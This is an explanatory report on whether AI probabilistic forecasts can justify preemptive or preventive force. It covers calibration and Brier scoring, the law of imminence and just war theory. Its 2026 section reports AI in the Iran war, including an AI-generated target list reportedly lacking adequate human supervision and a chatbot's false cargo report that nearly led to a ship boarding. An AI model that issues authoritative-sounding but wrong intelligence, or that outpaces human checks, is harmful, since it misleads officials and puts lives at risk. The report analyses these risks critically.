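# Should AI systems give probabilistic forecasts that can justify preemptive force?

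## Forecasts, calibration and striking first: the basic terms

Governments have long used predictions to decide whether to attack a rival before it attacks them, or to lock up a person before that person commits a crime. Human analysts made most of these predictions, usually in words such as "likely" or "probable". AI systems can now quickly give numerical predictions on almost any question. This report is about whether such a number can help justify force against a state or person that has not yet done any harm.

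Suppose an AI system forecasts a 0.8 probability that a neighbouring rival will attack within 30 days. The official who reads the forecast can bomb the rival's airfields this week, put the country's own forces on alert, call the rival's government, or wait. This case illustrates most of the subject's basic terms.

### What the number means

The official is holding a probabilistic forecast, a statement of the probability that a defined event will happen by a set date. "Attack" has to be defined clearly enough that two people could later agree whether one had happened, including whether shelling across the border or a cyberattack on the power grid counts. Without a date, nobody could ever show the forecast to be wrong. The forecast came from an AI forecaster, a system built on a language model or other machine-learning model that outputs probabilistic forecasts. A retrieval-augmented forecaster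 searches for news or documents and bases its probability on what it finds, so its forecasts can only be as good as the material it retrieves.

A single forecast of 0.8 is very hard to refute, because it leaves a one-in-five chance that the event won't happen. A long run of forecasts can be tested for calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. Of the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives 80%, about 80% happen. Suppose a system gives 0.8 to each of ten unrelated events. If it is calibrated, about eight should happen, but luck typically moves that count by about 1.3 in either direction (the standard deviation, √(10 × 0.8 × 0.2)), so six would be no great surprise. Over a hundred such forecasts the standard deviation is 4, so a count of 60 would be five standard deviations below the expected 80, which all but rules out good calibration. But few officials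 will ever have a hundred forecasts of war whose outcomes are known.

Calibration alone is not very useful. If a rival attacks in about one month out of a hundred, a forecaster who says 1% every month is perfectly calibrated but never gives a warning. That forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A forecaster can also have discrimination without calibration. A system that gives a probability of 0.6 before every attack and 0.4 before every quiet month separates the two perfectly. An official who knew its record could make excellent use of it, but one who took its numbers at face value would be badly misled.

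The 1% in that example is a base rate, meaning how often an event happens in a class of comparable cases. It doesn't take into account evidence specific to the current case. Choosing the class depends partly on judgement. The official might count the months in which this rival has attacked, or the months in which any state with troops massed on a border has attacked its neighbour, and the two base rates could be very different. A warning system's positive predictive value, the share of its alarms that turn out to be true, also depends on the base rate. When attacks are rare, that share can be low even for a good system.

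### Scoring three forecasts by hand

The usual single measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For N forecasts, with p for each probability and o for each outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower is better. Zero means certainty that was right every time, and 1 means certainty that was wrong every time. Suppose the official's system had earlier issued these three forecasts, each covering 30 days:

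| Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A attacks | 0.8 | Attack (1) | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| State B attacks | 0.8 | No attack (0) | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 |
| State C attacks | 0.1 | No attack (0) | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.69, and dividing by three gives a Brier score of 0.23. That is a poor result, only slightly better than the 0.25 that somebody who knew nothing would have scored by saying 0.5 each time. Saying one in three each time, the actual frequency in this set, would have scored 0.22 and beaten the system, although nobody could have known that frequency beforehand. Nearly all of the system's score comes from State B, because squaring gives confident mistakes much more weight. Had the system said 0.6 about State B, its score would have been about 0.14.

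Squaring the error also rewards honest forecasts. A forecaster who believes an event has a probability of 0.8, and reports 0.8, expects a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64, which is 0.16. Reporting 1 instead raises the expected score to 0.20, and reporting 0.5 raises it to 0.25. Whatever probability forecasters believe, they get the lowest expected score, which is the best, by reporting it.

A good Brier score can be misleading when the event is rare. If a rival attacks in one month out of a hundred, a forecaster who puts the probability of attack at 0 every month will average 0.01, which looks excellent, despite missing the attack. Scores are therefore comparable only between forecasters who answered the same questions. Researchers usually use the same questions to compare AI forecasters with superforecasters, people whose records in forecasting tournaments place them among the most accurate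 few percent.

### Striking first

Preemptive force is force used first against an attack believed to be imminent, as when an official bombs a rival's airfields because its aircraft are fuelled and about to take off. Preventive force is used first against a threat expected to mature later, as when the official bombs a weapons plant because the rival may be strong enough to attack in five years. Preventive detention applies similar reasoning to individuals, holding a person for what others predict that person will do rather than as punishment for something already done.

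A forecast with a 30-day window fits awkwardly between the first two, because a loaded bomber needs much less time than that and a weapons programme needs much more. Whether acting on it counts as preemption depends on imminence, the requirement that an attack be about to happen or, on wider readings, that the last chance to stop it be passing. The forecast gives the probability of an attack by a deadline, but not when the last chance to stop the attack will pass. Even if the chance of attack within a month is 80%, there may be three more weeks in which diplomacy could work.

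People easily confuse three questions about the official's position: whether the number is accurate, whether it meets the standard for using force, and who is accountable if it is wrong.

Scored records can in principle settle how accurate forecasts are, but not what standard must be met before using force, which is a legal and moral question. Some arguments imply that force is justified above a threshold probability, while others imply that no probability is enough by itself. So a perfectly calibrated forecast of 0.8 might still fail to justify a strike. An official with a worthless forecast might also be justified in striking because of intercepted orders.

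Responsibility is hard to separate from accuracy because acting on a forecast can destroy the evidence that would have tested it. If the official waits until the end of the month, everyone learns whether the attack came. If the official strikes and no attack follows, the forecast may have been wrong, or the strike may have prevented the attack, and there may be no way to tell which. The same problem arises when someone is detained because of a forecast that they will commit a crime, and they commit none while in a cell.

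### AI in decisions about force in 2026

Most of what is publicly known about military AI in 2026 concerns finding targets in a war already under way. The United States began its air and missile campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. Senior American officials said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons, as Klare reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). Maven, a software platform from Palantir, combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield, and proposes courses of action for the units that will strike. By the White House's count, American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. They hit more than 1,000 of those in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven, according to *What Is Maven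 Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

Claude, Anthropic's language model, was part of this system, though accounts of its role differ. Klare writes that commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type and rank them by strategic importance. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes Claude as an add-on to Maven, whose data fusion and damage assessment are older than any language model, and reports that Claude helps coordinate the other components but does not recommend targets directly. Both accounts may be right if an officer asks for a ranked list in plain English and other parts of Maven supply the targets. The Wall Street Journal reported in *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) that President Trump launched an attack that relied on Anthropic's tools only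 hours after announcing that the government would stop using them. Anthropic had refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

Picking targets is a different task from predicting an attack. The closest these accounts come to forecasting is a remark CSIS takes from a recent book on Maven, in which Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of the project at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, says that language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop possible courses of action. Judging intent is a large part of judging whether an attack is coming, but CSIS doesn't mention any probabilities attached to those judgements or any record of how often they were right.

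The Iran war has already produced a dispute over who is responsible for a targeting error. On its first day, an American cruise missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a military base, and American intelligence maps did not show that it had become a school. Officials told the New York Times that the cause was probably human error and not new technology. Sources gave a similar account to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. But Klare cites a preliminary military assessment that the school was on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, and Defense One argues that the speed of targeting had outrun the military's ability to check its data. Human error in the map does not rule out a fault in the system that passed the error on so quickly.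 Amir Husain, who has written a book on AI and warfare, gives the standard legal view in *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026), which is that the laws of armed conflict hold a person accountable whatever the level of automation. That principle is less helpful for deciding which person is accountable when one agency kept the map, another ran the software and a third approved the strike.

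Intelligence agencies are closer than targeting staffs to the official's Monday-morning report, since warning of attack is part of their job. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reported that the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said on 9 April 2026 that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing Politico, went further and called the report fully autonomous, and Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) said no human was involved in writing it. Defense One's article does not give the report's subject or indicate whether it contained a forecast.

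Ellis's plans for the next few years may matter more. He said that AI "coworkers" would help analysts draft key judgments, the main conclusions of an assessment, but would not do their thinking for them. An agency would normally use those judgments to tell an official how likely an attack is. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's own journal, warns that analysts may give too much weight to AI-generated assessments because they sound authoritative.

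In the spring of 2026, during the Iran war, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026), citing four unnamed sources in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, write that armed personnel prepared to board the ship and military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and found that its author, an analyst at a special operations command, had used a chatbot that misidentified the cargo. One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war".

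The chatbot was wrong about the present, so this was not a failed forecast. Officials who doubted its report about the ship's cargo could go back to the evidence and correct it before anyone boarded. A forecast would have been more dangerous in one respect. The official who was given the 0.8 probability of an attack can check the sources behind the number and the system's past record, but cannot know whether the attack will happen until it comes or the 30 days run out.

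No government in these accounts publicly gives an AI forecast as its reason for striking first, including in the Iran war, whose official justification is covered in the case histories. This is weak evidence about what officials read in private, because a government that had relied on such a forecast would have good reasons not to disclose it, such as protecting its sources or avoiding questions about the system's record.

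## What imminence requires in law and just war theory

A government that cited a forecast as its reason for striking first would have to justify the strike as self-defence, and that justification would depend on whether the attack it feared was imminent. Lawyers still take their best-known test of imminence from a nineteenth-century dispute over the steamboat Caroline.

### The *Caroline*

In December 1837, rebels against British rule in Canada, joined by American sympathisers, seized Navy Island, on the Canadian side of the Niagara River. An American steamer, the *Caroline*, brought them men and supplies. *The 'Caroline' Affair in the Evolving International Law of Self-Defense* (Waxman, 2018) describes how Canadian militia under British authority crossed the river on the night of 29 December to the American shore, where the steamer was docked. They drove off the crew, set the ship on fire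 and let the current take it towards the falls, and one American died.

Daniel Webster, who became the American secretary of state in 1841, did not accept that this was self-defence. In a letter to the British minister in Washington, reprinted in Webster's *Diplomatic and Official Papers*, he wrote that Britain would have to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The formula doesn't contain the word "imminent". Britain also had to show that its men had done nothing unreasonable or excessive, that warning the people on board would have been impracticable or useless, that the raiders could not have waited for daylight, and that seizing the ship would not have been enough.

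The British envoy, Lord Ashburton, accepted the principle in July 1842 but disputed the facts. By his account, the rebels had several hundred men and twelve guns on Navy Island and were already firing at people on the Canadian shore, while an American militia regiment stationed nearby looked on. He asked when a country's right to defend itself begins if cannon fire from across the border is destroying lives and property and its complaints have long gone unanswered. He added that the commanding officer had expected to find the ship at the island and had to decide on the spot what to do when he found it on the American side.

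The most famous test for striking first comes from the *Caroline* incident, in which the shooting had already started. Webster and Ashburton were arguing about whether Britain could enter a neutral country to stop an attack in progress. Neither had to decide how confident a government must be about an attack that has not begun. Green notes in *Docking the Caroline* that a number of scholars now question whether the incident is relevant to modern law at all. Webster's test became a general rule largely because later authorities treated it as one. The Nuremberg tribunal applied it when rejecting the defence that Germany had invaded Norway to forestall an Allied landing, and the Tokyo tribunal also cited it.

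### Article 51 and what survives it

The UN Charter of 1945 added a general ban on force to this older law. Article 2(4) forbids states to threaten or use force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any other state. Unless the Security Council authorises force, a state has to rely on Article 51, which preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

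Lawyers disagree about whether a state can ever invoke that right before the attack. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption* (Deeks, 2015) sets out the two sides. The international lawyers Ian Brownlie, Louis Henkin and Philip Jessup read the words literally and concluded that a state has no right to use force without an armed attack. Henkin's reason was that an actual attack is unambiguous, open to proof and hard to misinterpret or fabricate. Brownlie allowed exceptions, though. He thought that if a state had announced that it would attack and its fleet was approaching, the victim might intercept the ships on the high seas. Lawyers on the other side emphasise the word "inherent". They argue that the Charter's drafters preserved the existing right of self-defence, and that this right included force against an imminent attack.

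The International Court of Justice has not settled the question. *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law*, an article from the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy, cites the court's 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States* as support for the literal view. But Deeks notes that the judges in that case declined to give an opinion on responses to an imminent attack. ANU Reporter pointed out in 2025 that the Security Council has also never clearly endorsed force before an attack.

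Most states and lawyers now hold a position between two extremes, which Deeks describes as minority views: that a state must suffer the first blow before using force, and that preventive war is lawful. In 2004 a panel of senior figures advising the UN Secretary-General concluded that a threatened state may act if the attack is imminent, no other means would deflect it and the response is proportionate. In 2025 Middle East Eye reported the legal scholar Marko Milanovic's view that most international lawyers regard force against a merely anticipated future threat as "legally untenable". Cohen and Shany, writing in Just Security that year, also found no right to preventive self-defence.

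The hard cases lie between an attack about to start and a danger that may never develop. Deeks uses "anticipatory" for force used when a state is virtually certain an attack is about to happen, and "pre-emptive" for force meant to stop a particular, tangible course of action that will probably soon become an attack. Much of the argument over imminence is about whether pre-emptive force in her sense is lawful.

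The record of how states react to such strikes is thin. Israel met little criticism at the UN for attacking Egypt's air force in 1967. When it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned it, as Michael Schmitt recalls in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025). Yet when Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor at al Kibar in 2007, hardly any government objected, although Syria was still some way from producing material for a bomb. Deeks suggests that the reactions differed partly because Iraq was building its reactor openly and letting inspectors in, whereas Syria was building in secret with North Korean help, and partly because the CIA afterwards released a 12-minute video and a detailed briefing on the Syrian site. She doubts that this is the whole explanation, and suggests that governments may also be growing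 more tolerant of such strikes. The muted response to one strike isn't enough to show this, since governments stay silent for many reasons besides approval.

### Walzer's test and June 1967

Just war theory, the branch of ethics about when and how people may fight, has its own version of this dispute. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), probably the field's most influential modern book, Michael Walzer argued that Webster's formula was too strict because it would permit little more than a reflex, like raising one's arms just before a punch lands. He also rejected the preventive wars that European powers once fought to keep rivals from growing too strong, because a neighbour doesn't threaten anyone merely by getting stronger.

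Walzer would permit a first strike only against what he called a sufficient threat, which has three parts: a manifest intent to injure, enough active preparation to make that intent a positive danger, and a situation in which waiting, or doing anything other than fighting, greatly magnifies the risk. He did not count boasts as proof of intent, and he did not count an ordinary arms race as active preparation unless one side broke an agreed or tacit limit.

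His main example of a justified first strike was Israel's in June 1967. In mid-May, Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, moved his army into the Sinai and told the UN peacekeepers there to leave. He then closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, a step Israel had long said it would treat as an act of war. He announced that Egypt would aim to destroy Israel if war came, and at the end of the month he signed a defence pact with Jordan. Diplomatic efforts to reopen the straits were failing. Egypt could keep its regular army on the border indefinitely, but Israel depended on reservists and could not keep them away from their jobs for long. On 5 June Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground.

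Walzer reached this verdict without claiming that Egypt was about to attack. He thought Nasser would have considered it a great victory to keep the straits closed and his army in place without a war. Menachem Begin, who had joined the Israeli cabinet just before the fighting, said in 1982 that the Egyptian troop concentrations did not prove that Nasser had been about to attack. This is a problem for lawyers who cite 1967 as the classic case of anticipatory self-defence, but less so for Walzer. On his test, Israel might have been justified even if a forecaster had put the probability of an Egyptian attack that month well below one half, because of what Egypt had already done and the danger of waiting. Without those facts, a high probability of attack would not have been enough.

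### The 2002 strategy and the Bethlehem principles

The attacks of 11 September 2001 led the United States to argue for a much wider right to act first. In its National Security Strategy of 2002, the administration of George W. Bush claimed this right "even if uncertainty remains" about when and where the enemy would attack. It argued that terrorists, or hostile states with weapons of mass destruction, could strike with little or no warning and kill so many people that a government could not safely wait. The administration called this preemption, but several scholars whom Deeks cites consider it preventive war. Australia, Japan and Britain defended versions of the idea. Japan, whose version was fairly narrow, spoke of acting on firm evidence that North Korea was planning a missile attack. The United States has seldom relied on the doctrine as a legal defence, and even its formal case for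 invading Iraq in 2003 rested on Security Council resolutions.

Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published a more careful attempt to widen imminence in 2012. His principles concern attacks by armed groups such as al-Qaeda rather than by states. To judge whether an attack is imminent, he would have a government consider:

- the nature and immediacy of the threat;
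- the probability of an attack;
- whether the attack would be part of a continuing pattern of armed activity;
- the likely scale of the attack and the harm it would do if nobody acted;
- the likelihood of later opportunities to act effectively while doing less harm to others.

A government could conclude that an attack was imminent without knowing where it would happen or exactly what form it would take, as long as it had a "reasonable and objective basis" for that conclusion.

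This list is a more promising starting point than Webster's letter for a government holding a probabilistic forecast, because it treats probability as a separate factor. But Bethlehem gave no minimum probability and no rule for weighing one factor against another. A government could therefore argue that a small chance of catastrophe met the test of imminence, and its critics could use the same list to argue that it didn't. Some lawyers objected that his principles reflected the legal opinions of powerful states more than the practice of states in general. Governments were more receptive, and in 2017 the attorneys general of Britain and Australia both gave speeches defending a flexible view of imminence. The American attorney general, Eric Holder, had made a similar argument in 2012 about killing terrorism suspects, saying that the president need not wait until the precise time, place and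 manner of an attack became clear.

### What a 90% forecast could satisfy

Lawful self-defence can involve prediction. Even after an attack, Deeks points out, a state may use force only if it expects the attacker to strike again. The disagreement is over what a government needs besides a good prediction, which depends on the purpose of the imminence requirement.

Suppose an AI forecaster with an excellent calibration record gives a 90% probability that State B will attack State A in three years. State B has not mobilised, threatened anyone or started an unusual weapons programme. The forecast rests on general patterns, such as a worsening dispute over a river and faster economic growth in B than in A.

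If imminence means closeness in time, the forecast fails however accurate it is, because even an attack that is certain to come is still three years away. The delay matters because A can use it to negotiate, find allies or build defences, and because B's government may fall or change its mind. Matthew Waxman, in an earlier article that Deeks quotes, adds that waiting reduces mistakes, since an adversary's intentions become clearer as the attack approaches. If B later prepared to attack, the same forecaster's prediction for the coming week could help to show that the danger was close. Even then, 90% might be too low, because Deeks takes the narrow standard to require virtual certainty.

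Many lawyers who want a wider rule treat an attack's closeness in time as a proxy for certainty and necessity. An attack that is minutes away is usually certain, and force is usually the only way left to stop it. They argue that a state that could be sure of both much earlier shouldn't have to wait. Under Schmitt's "last window of opportunity" standard, a state may strike when an attack is almost certain and the state must act at once to defend itself in any meaningful way. Thomas Oakley, a retired military lawyer, goes further in the Lieber Institute's *Through the Looking Glass, Again* (2026), arguing that imminence is only one consideration within necessity and that the window for effective action can close before an attack is imminent in the ordinary sense.

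The 90% forecast could partly meet this standard. One in ten such forecasts would be followed by no attack, which may be too many for "almost certain", but a better forecaster could in principle reach 99%. Necessity is harder to establish, because A also needs to know whether anything short of force would prevent the attack. Suppose the 90% assumes that A carries on as before, and that the probability would fall to 25% if A offered a treaty over the river and fortified the border. Then A has an alternative, and a strike is unnecessary. Suppose instead that no peaceful measure would bring the probability below 85%, and that in six months B will install air defences that make a strike impossible. A would then be about to lose its last chance to prevent the attack, even though the attack was still years off.

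To make that argument, A also needs forecasts of what would happen under policies it has not tried. A good general forecasting record gives only limited support for these, since nobody can score a forecast about a policy that a government rejected.

Even so, the broad tests that lawyers defend would exclude this case. Schmitt requires intent and capability, and an aggressor that has "irrevocably committed itself to attack". Oakley requires that the adversary threaten or commit an armed attack, or measures tantamount to one. He would count a long campaign through proxy forces, or the building of an arsenal that could destroy another state, but State B has done nothing comparable. A three-year forecast could pass only a cruder test that requires no more than near-certainty and a closing window for action. Some writing on AI comes close to such a test. Grimal and Pollard (2022), in *Embodied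 Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, would let AI systems lawfully authorise force against grave threats that are not imminent, a position they call highly provocative. Iruobe and Uhumuavbi (2026), in *Retaliatory sovereignty*, write that states increasingly base claims of self-defence on predictive risk assessments and algorithmic threat identification, which stretch the limits of Article 51.

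The requirement that an adversary must already have done something has a different basis. Jeff McMahan, the philosopher who wrote *Killing in War* (2009), holds that people become liable to attack through their own actions. Someone who is liable is not wronged by necessary and proportionate force. On this view, imminence matters because a state that is about to attack has normally taken steps, such as issuing orders or moving troops, that make at least some of its people liable. The nearest legal idea is interceptive self-defence, the Israeli lawyer Yoram Dinstein's term for force against an attack to which the other side has committed itself in an apparently irrevocable way. In his best-known example, which is hypothetical, American forces sink the Japanese fleet on its way to Pearl Harbor.

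No forecast, however accurate, can satisfy this requirement. A probability that B will attack, whether 90% or 100%, describes what B is likely to do, but the people A's bombs would kill have not yet done anything to A. Some of B's current pilots will have left the air force in three years, and some who would fly in the attack may still be at school. Walzer's test gives the same result more directly, because B has shown no intent and made no active preparation.

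A might reply that such a confident forecast must be based on some sign of what B is planning. If the system has found evidence of a secret decision to attack, then B's leaders have already acted, and A's analysts can look for the orders, purchases or messages that would confirm it. Such preparations might make the leaders liable. But if the system is only extrapolating from disputes over rivers and shifts in power, B's leaders may not have decided anything, and whoever eventually gives the order may not yet be in office. Either kind of evidence could produce the same 90% forecast, so an official who sees only the number can't tell which kind the system used.

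### How wide should the rule be?

The best argument for a wide rule is that some attacks give no usable warning. Webster's formula suits armies that mass at a border for days. Christopher Greenwood, a British international lawyer and later a judge of the International Court of Justice, argued that an attack with weapons of mass destruction can reasonably count as imminent earlier than a conventional one, since a government can do little to protect its people once the weapon is on its way. Terrorists hide their preparations. A cyberattack can reach its target in less than a second, and Deeks notes that a visible build-up will rarely precede it. A rule that makes the victim wait for certainty in such cases may leave it no defence. Schmitt has also warned that states in danger will ignore a rule they think suicidal, which would weaken the law more than a sensible revision would.

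This case is strong for weapons that are already in hostile hands, but it gets weaker as the danger becomes more distant. Schmitt's application of his test to Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025 shows how much room for disagreement the test leaves. On intent, he thought Israel could reasonably take decades of Iranian threats at face value. Iran had no nuclear weapon, and in March the American director of national intelligence had said that Iran was not building one. Schmitt was nevertheless willing to extend "capability" to a weapon that Iran might soon acquire, since it could assemble one in secret and hide it underground. He found it hardest to judge whether this was Israel's last window of opportunity to defend itself, because American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet two days after the strikes began. He concluded that lawyers could make a respectable argument either way. Milanovic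 thought the attack almost certainly illegal. According to an essay in Just Security, Israel told the Security Council that the threat was "existential and imminent".

Defenders of a narrow rule can cite that disagreement as evidence. The government that fears an attack is also the one that decides whether it is imminent, often using intelligence it won't publish, but other governments can see for themselves when an army crosses a border. A broader standard would also have to apply to every country. ANU Reporter raised the example of Japan, where some people have discussed acquiring nuclear weapons, and asked what China and North Korea might conclude from the precedent set in Iran.

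Michael Doyle, a political scientist who himself favours allowing some force before an attack, warned that states may end up preempting each other's preemptive strikes. Accurate forecasters could make this worse. Suppose State A and State B each have one, and each state is known to strike when its forecast of attack reaches 80%. A's forecast has to include the chance that B will strike out of fear of A, and B's has to do the same for A. A false alarm on one side could therefore raise both forecasts until one state attacked. Both forecasts might have been well calibrated, even though neither government had wanted a war. If each state waited for the other to take a hostile step, rising forecasts alone would not set off a strike.

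The narrow rule has a real drawback in the rare case where the first hostile step is also the decisive blow, such as a surprise nuclear launch. This is a weaker reason to strike three years before an attack, because other measures are still available. State A could disperse its forces, strengthen its defences or seek a treaty with an ally. It could also take its evidence to the Security Council, which can lawfully authorise force against a threat to the peace long before any attack is imminent. The UN panel of 2004 recommended this for governments with a good case for preventive action. A veto could still block authorisation, and the Council's members would probably want to see the evidence behind the 90% forecast.

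## The moral argument over acting on a probability

Lawyers who favour a flexible reading of imminence treat the probability of attack as one factor among several. After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a few American scholars argued for giving it much more weight. In *Using Force* (2004), John Yoo, a former Justice Department lawyer in the Bush administration, argued that states should judge a threat less by how soon an attack would come and more by how probable and harmful it would be. He thought imminence was a rule borrowed from criminal law that made little sense between states. In *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum* (2005), Eric Posner and Alan Sykes modelled a state's decision to use force against a "rogue" state and concluded that, under certain conditions, the law might rightly allow force before an attack was imminent. The federal judge Richard Posner made a similar case to a general audience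 in *Preventive War* (2004).

### Striking when the expected benefit exceeds the cost

A simple version of their shared idea is that a state should strike if

p × e × H > C

where p is the probability that the rival will attack if nobody stops it, H is the harm the attack would do, e is the share of that harm the strike would avert, and C is the harm the strike itself would do. The left side is the expected harm averted. Dividing both sides by e × H gives the threshold probability, C / (e × H).

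Suppose the attack would kill 10,000 people, and bombing the rival's airfields would prevent half of those deaths but kill 2,000 people. The threshold probability for ordering the strike is 2,000 / (0.5 × 10,000), or 0.4. An official with a forecast of 0.8 would expect the strike to prevent 4,000 deaths and cause 2,000, so should order it. If the strike would prevent only a quarter of the deaths, the threshold doubles to 0.8. If it would prevent less than a fifth, even certainty of attack would not justify it. The AI forecaster supplies only the probability of attack. The official has to get the other three numbers elsewhere, and an error in any of them matters as much as an error in the forecast.

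The strike may also start a war that would not otherwise have happened. Suppose such a war would kill another 10,000 people. The simplest correction is to multiply those deaths by the chance that the strike starts the war and add the result to C. This may overstate the harm of striking, because if the rival was going to attack anyway, a war was already coming. A smaller correction also multiplies the deaths by 1 − p, so that they count only in the cases where no attack was coming.

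| Chance that the strike starts a war | Threshold, counting the war's deaths in every case | Threshold, counting them only if no attack was coming |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

If the chance of starting a war is 0.2, the official's forecast of 0.8 only just reaches the threshold in the middle column but easily passes the one on the right. The forecast does not help in choosing between the columns. *Incompleteness and the precautionary principle* (2004), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, argues that this kind of uncertainty favours caution. A government does not know the results of either waiting or war, but the results of waiting are usually easier to foresee.

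The threshold also depends on whose deaths count. Richard Posner compares the costs and benefits "to the nation". If 50 of the 2,000 people killed by the strike belong to the attacking air force and the government counts only them, C is 50 and the threshold falls to 0.01. The government would then be permitted to kill 1,950 foreigners to avert a one-in-a-hundred chance of attack. Yoo would instead weigh costs and benefits to the stability of the international system, which at least takes other countries into account.

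Another problem is that the inequality compares striking only with doing nothing. Richard Posner avoided this by including defence as an option in a numerical example, which Crooked Timber's *Posner and Becker Comedy Gold* (2004) quoted to mock. In the example, an attack has a probability of 0.5 and would cost the victim 100, so its expected cost is 50. Spending 15 on defence would cut the expected cost to 20, for a total of 35. A preventive strike that removed the danger entirely would cost 5, so Posner considered it justified. The blog complained that he had made up convenient numbers instead of trying the method on Iraq, where he would have needed a probability that Saddam Hussein had the weapons.

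Considering alternatives can change whether a strike is justified. In the airfield case, suppose that putting the country's own forces on alert would prevent 30% of the deaths and kill nobody. The strike would prevent 50%, so if the attack were certain, the strike would prevent 2,000 more of the 10,000 deaths than the alert would. Since the strike also kills 2,000 people, the threshold rises from 0.4 to 1.

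Very large harms lower the threshold. If the attack would kill a million people and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold is 0.4%, so a forecast of 0.5% would justify the strike. Some philosophers accept this even for individuals, and would allow someone to kill a person whose unjust attack is distant and unlikely if it would be terrible enough. But almost nobody could check whether a forecaster's 0.5% should have been 0.1%, a difference that would reverse the decision.

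### If every state did the same sum

In *Preventive War*, the philosopher David Luban (2004) tests a rule about war by asking what would happen if most states followed it most of the time. He considers a rule that a state may attack an emerging threat whenever the state would do better to fight early than to wait. This rule would have allowed the United States or the Soviet Union to strike first during the Cold War if either had a momentary military advantage. In 2004 it might have allowed first strikes between North Korea and Japan, Ethiopia and Eritrea, or Israel and Syria. Even Henry Kissinger warned before the Iraq war against making prevention a principle that every nation could use.

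Luban adds that the rule would apply where human judgement is weakest. Reasonable people disagree about distant threats, and leaders seldom think clearly when the stakes are very high. The rival's own leaders may not know what they will do in a few years. Luban also shares Doyle's worry that states will preempt each other's preemptive strikes, and *Invading the Moon* (Healy, 2004) raises the same concern. Under the general rule those strikes would be lawful, because each state would really have become a danger to the other. Luban gives less weight to the danger that governments will exaggerate threats in bad faith, because his other objections apply even to honest governments.

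Defenders of prevention usually reply that if Britain and France had fought Hitler before Germany rearmed, they might have prevented a far worse war. Luban partly agrees. He would allow preventive war against a rogue state that poses a grave threat, but only by the country under threat. But the case for acting early against Germany did not depend on a forecast alone because, as Luban points out, Hitler had praised violence and aggression from the start of his career and had put his ideas into practice.

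Another reply is that AI forecasters could improve the judgement that Luban distrusts. Crooked Timber's *Consequentialism for beginners* (2004) notes that perfectly rational decision-makers would do best by judging each case separately, and that people need general rules because they are not perfectly rational. If AI helped governments calculate better, the case for a strict rule would be weaker. However, a system with a proven record of estimating p might have no record of estimating e, C or the chance of starting a war.

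### Killing people who have done nothing yet

Everything in the inequality is a quantity of harm, so it makes no difference whether the people killed by the strike had done anything to deserve it. Jeff McMahan, who holds that people become liable to attack through their own actions, thinks this leaves out the main moral issue. In *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* he imagines a five-year-old with a rare combination of genes. More than 99% of people who have it become serial killers, even after the best treatment. The boy already torments animals and is fascinated by murderers, but he has committed no crime. McMahan asks whether the state may lock him up for life.

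McMahan expects that many people would reluctantly accept confining the boy. He argues that the state would still be wronging him. It would be treating him like someone quarantined for other people's safety, not like a criminal who has forfeited some of his rights. It would owe him compensation and as normal and happy a life as possible. Since the forecast is more than 99% accurate, the injustice can't come from a risk of error.

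Most of the people a preventive war would kill are in the boy's position. Even if a country's leaders are planning an attack, its soldiers may not know about it. An official who accepted this objection could still use the inequality by giving extra weight to the deaths of people who are not liable. If each of those deaths counted double, the threshold in the airfield example would rise from 0.4 to 0.8, and at two and a half times it would reach 1. McMahan says the consequences of not going to war, considered impartially, would have to be disastrous, but he does not propose a multiplier.

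McMahan still thinks that prevention is sometimes just. He argues that all defence is against future harm, and that an attack in progress matters partly because it is good evidence of harm to come. He describes a patient who will soon be temporarily paralysed and whose enemy has written detailed plans to kill him while he is helpless. The police don't believe the patient, and he has nowhere else to go. McMahan thinks the patient is permitted to kill the enemy days before any attack. He would say the same if the enemy had made no plans but had firmly decided to commit the murder, because that decision makes the enemy responsible for the danger. He writes that the moral and legal status of preventive defence would be profoundly different if people had an infallible "intentionometer".

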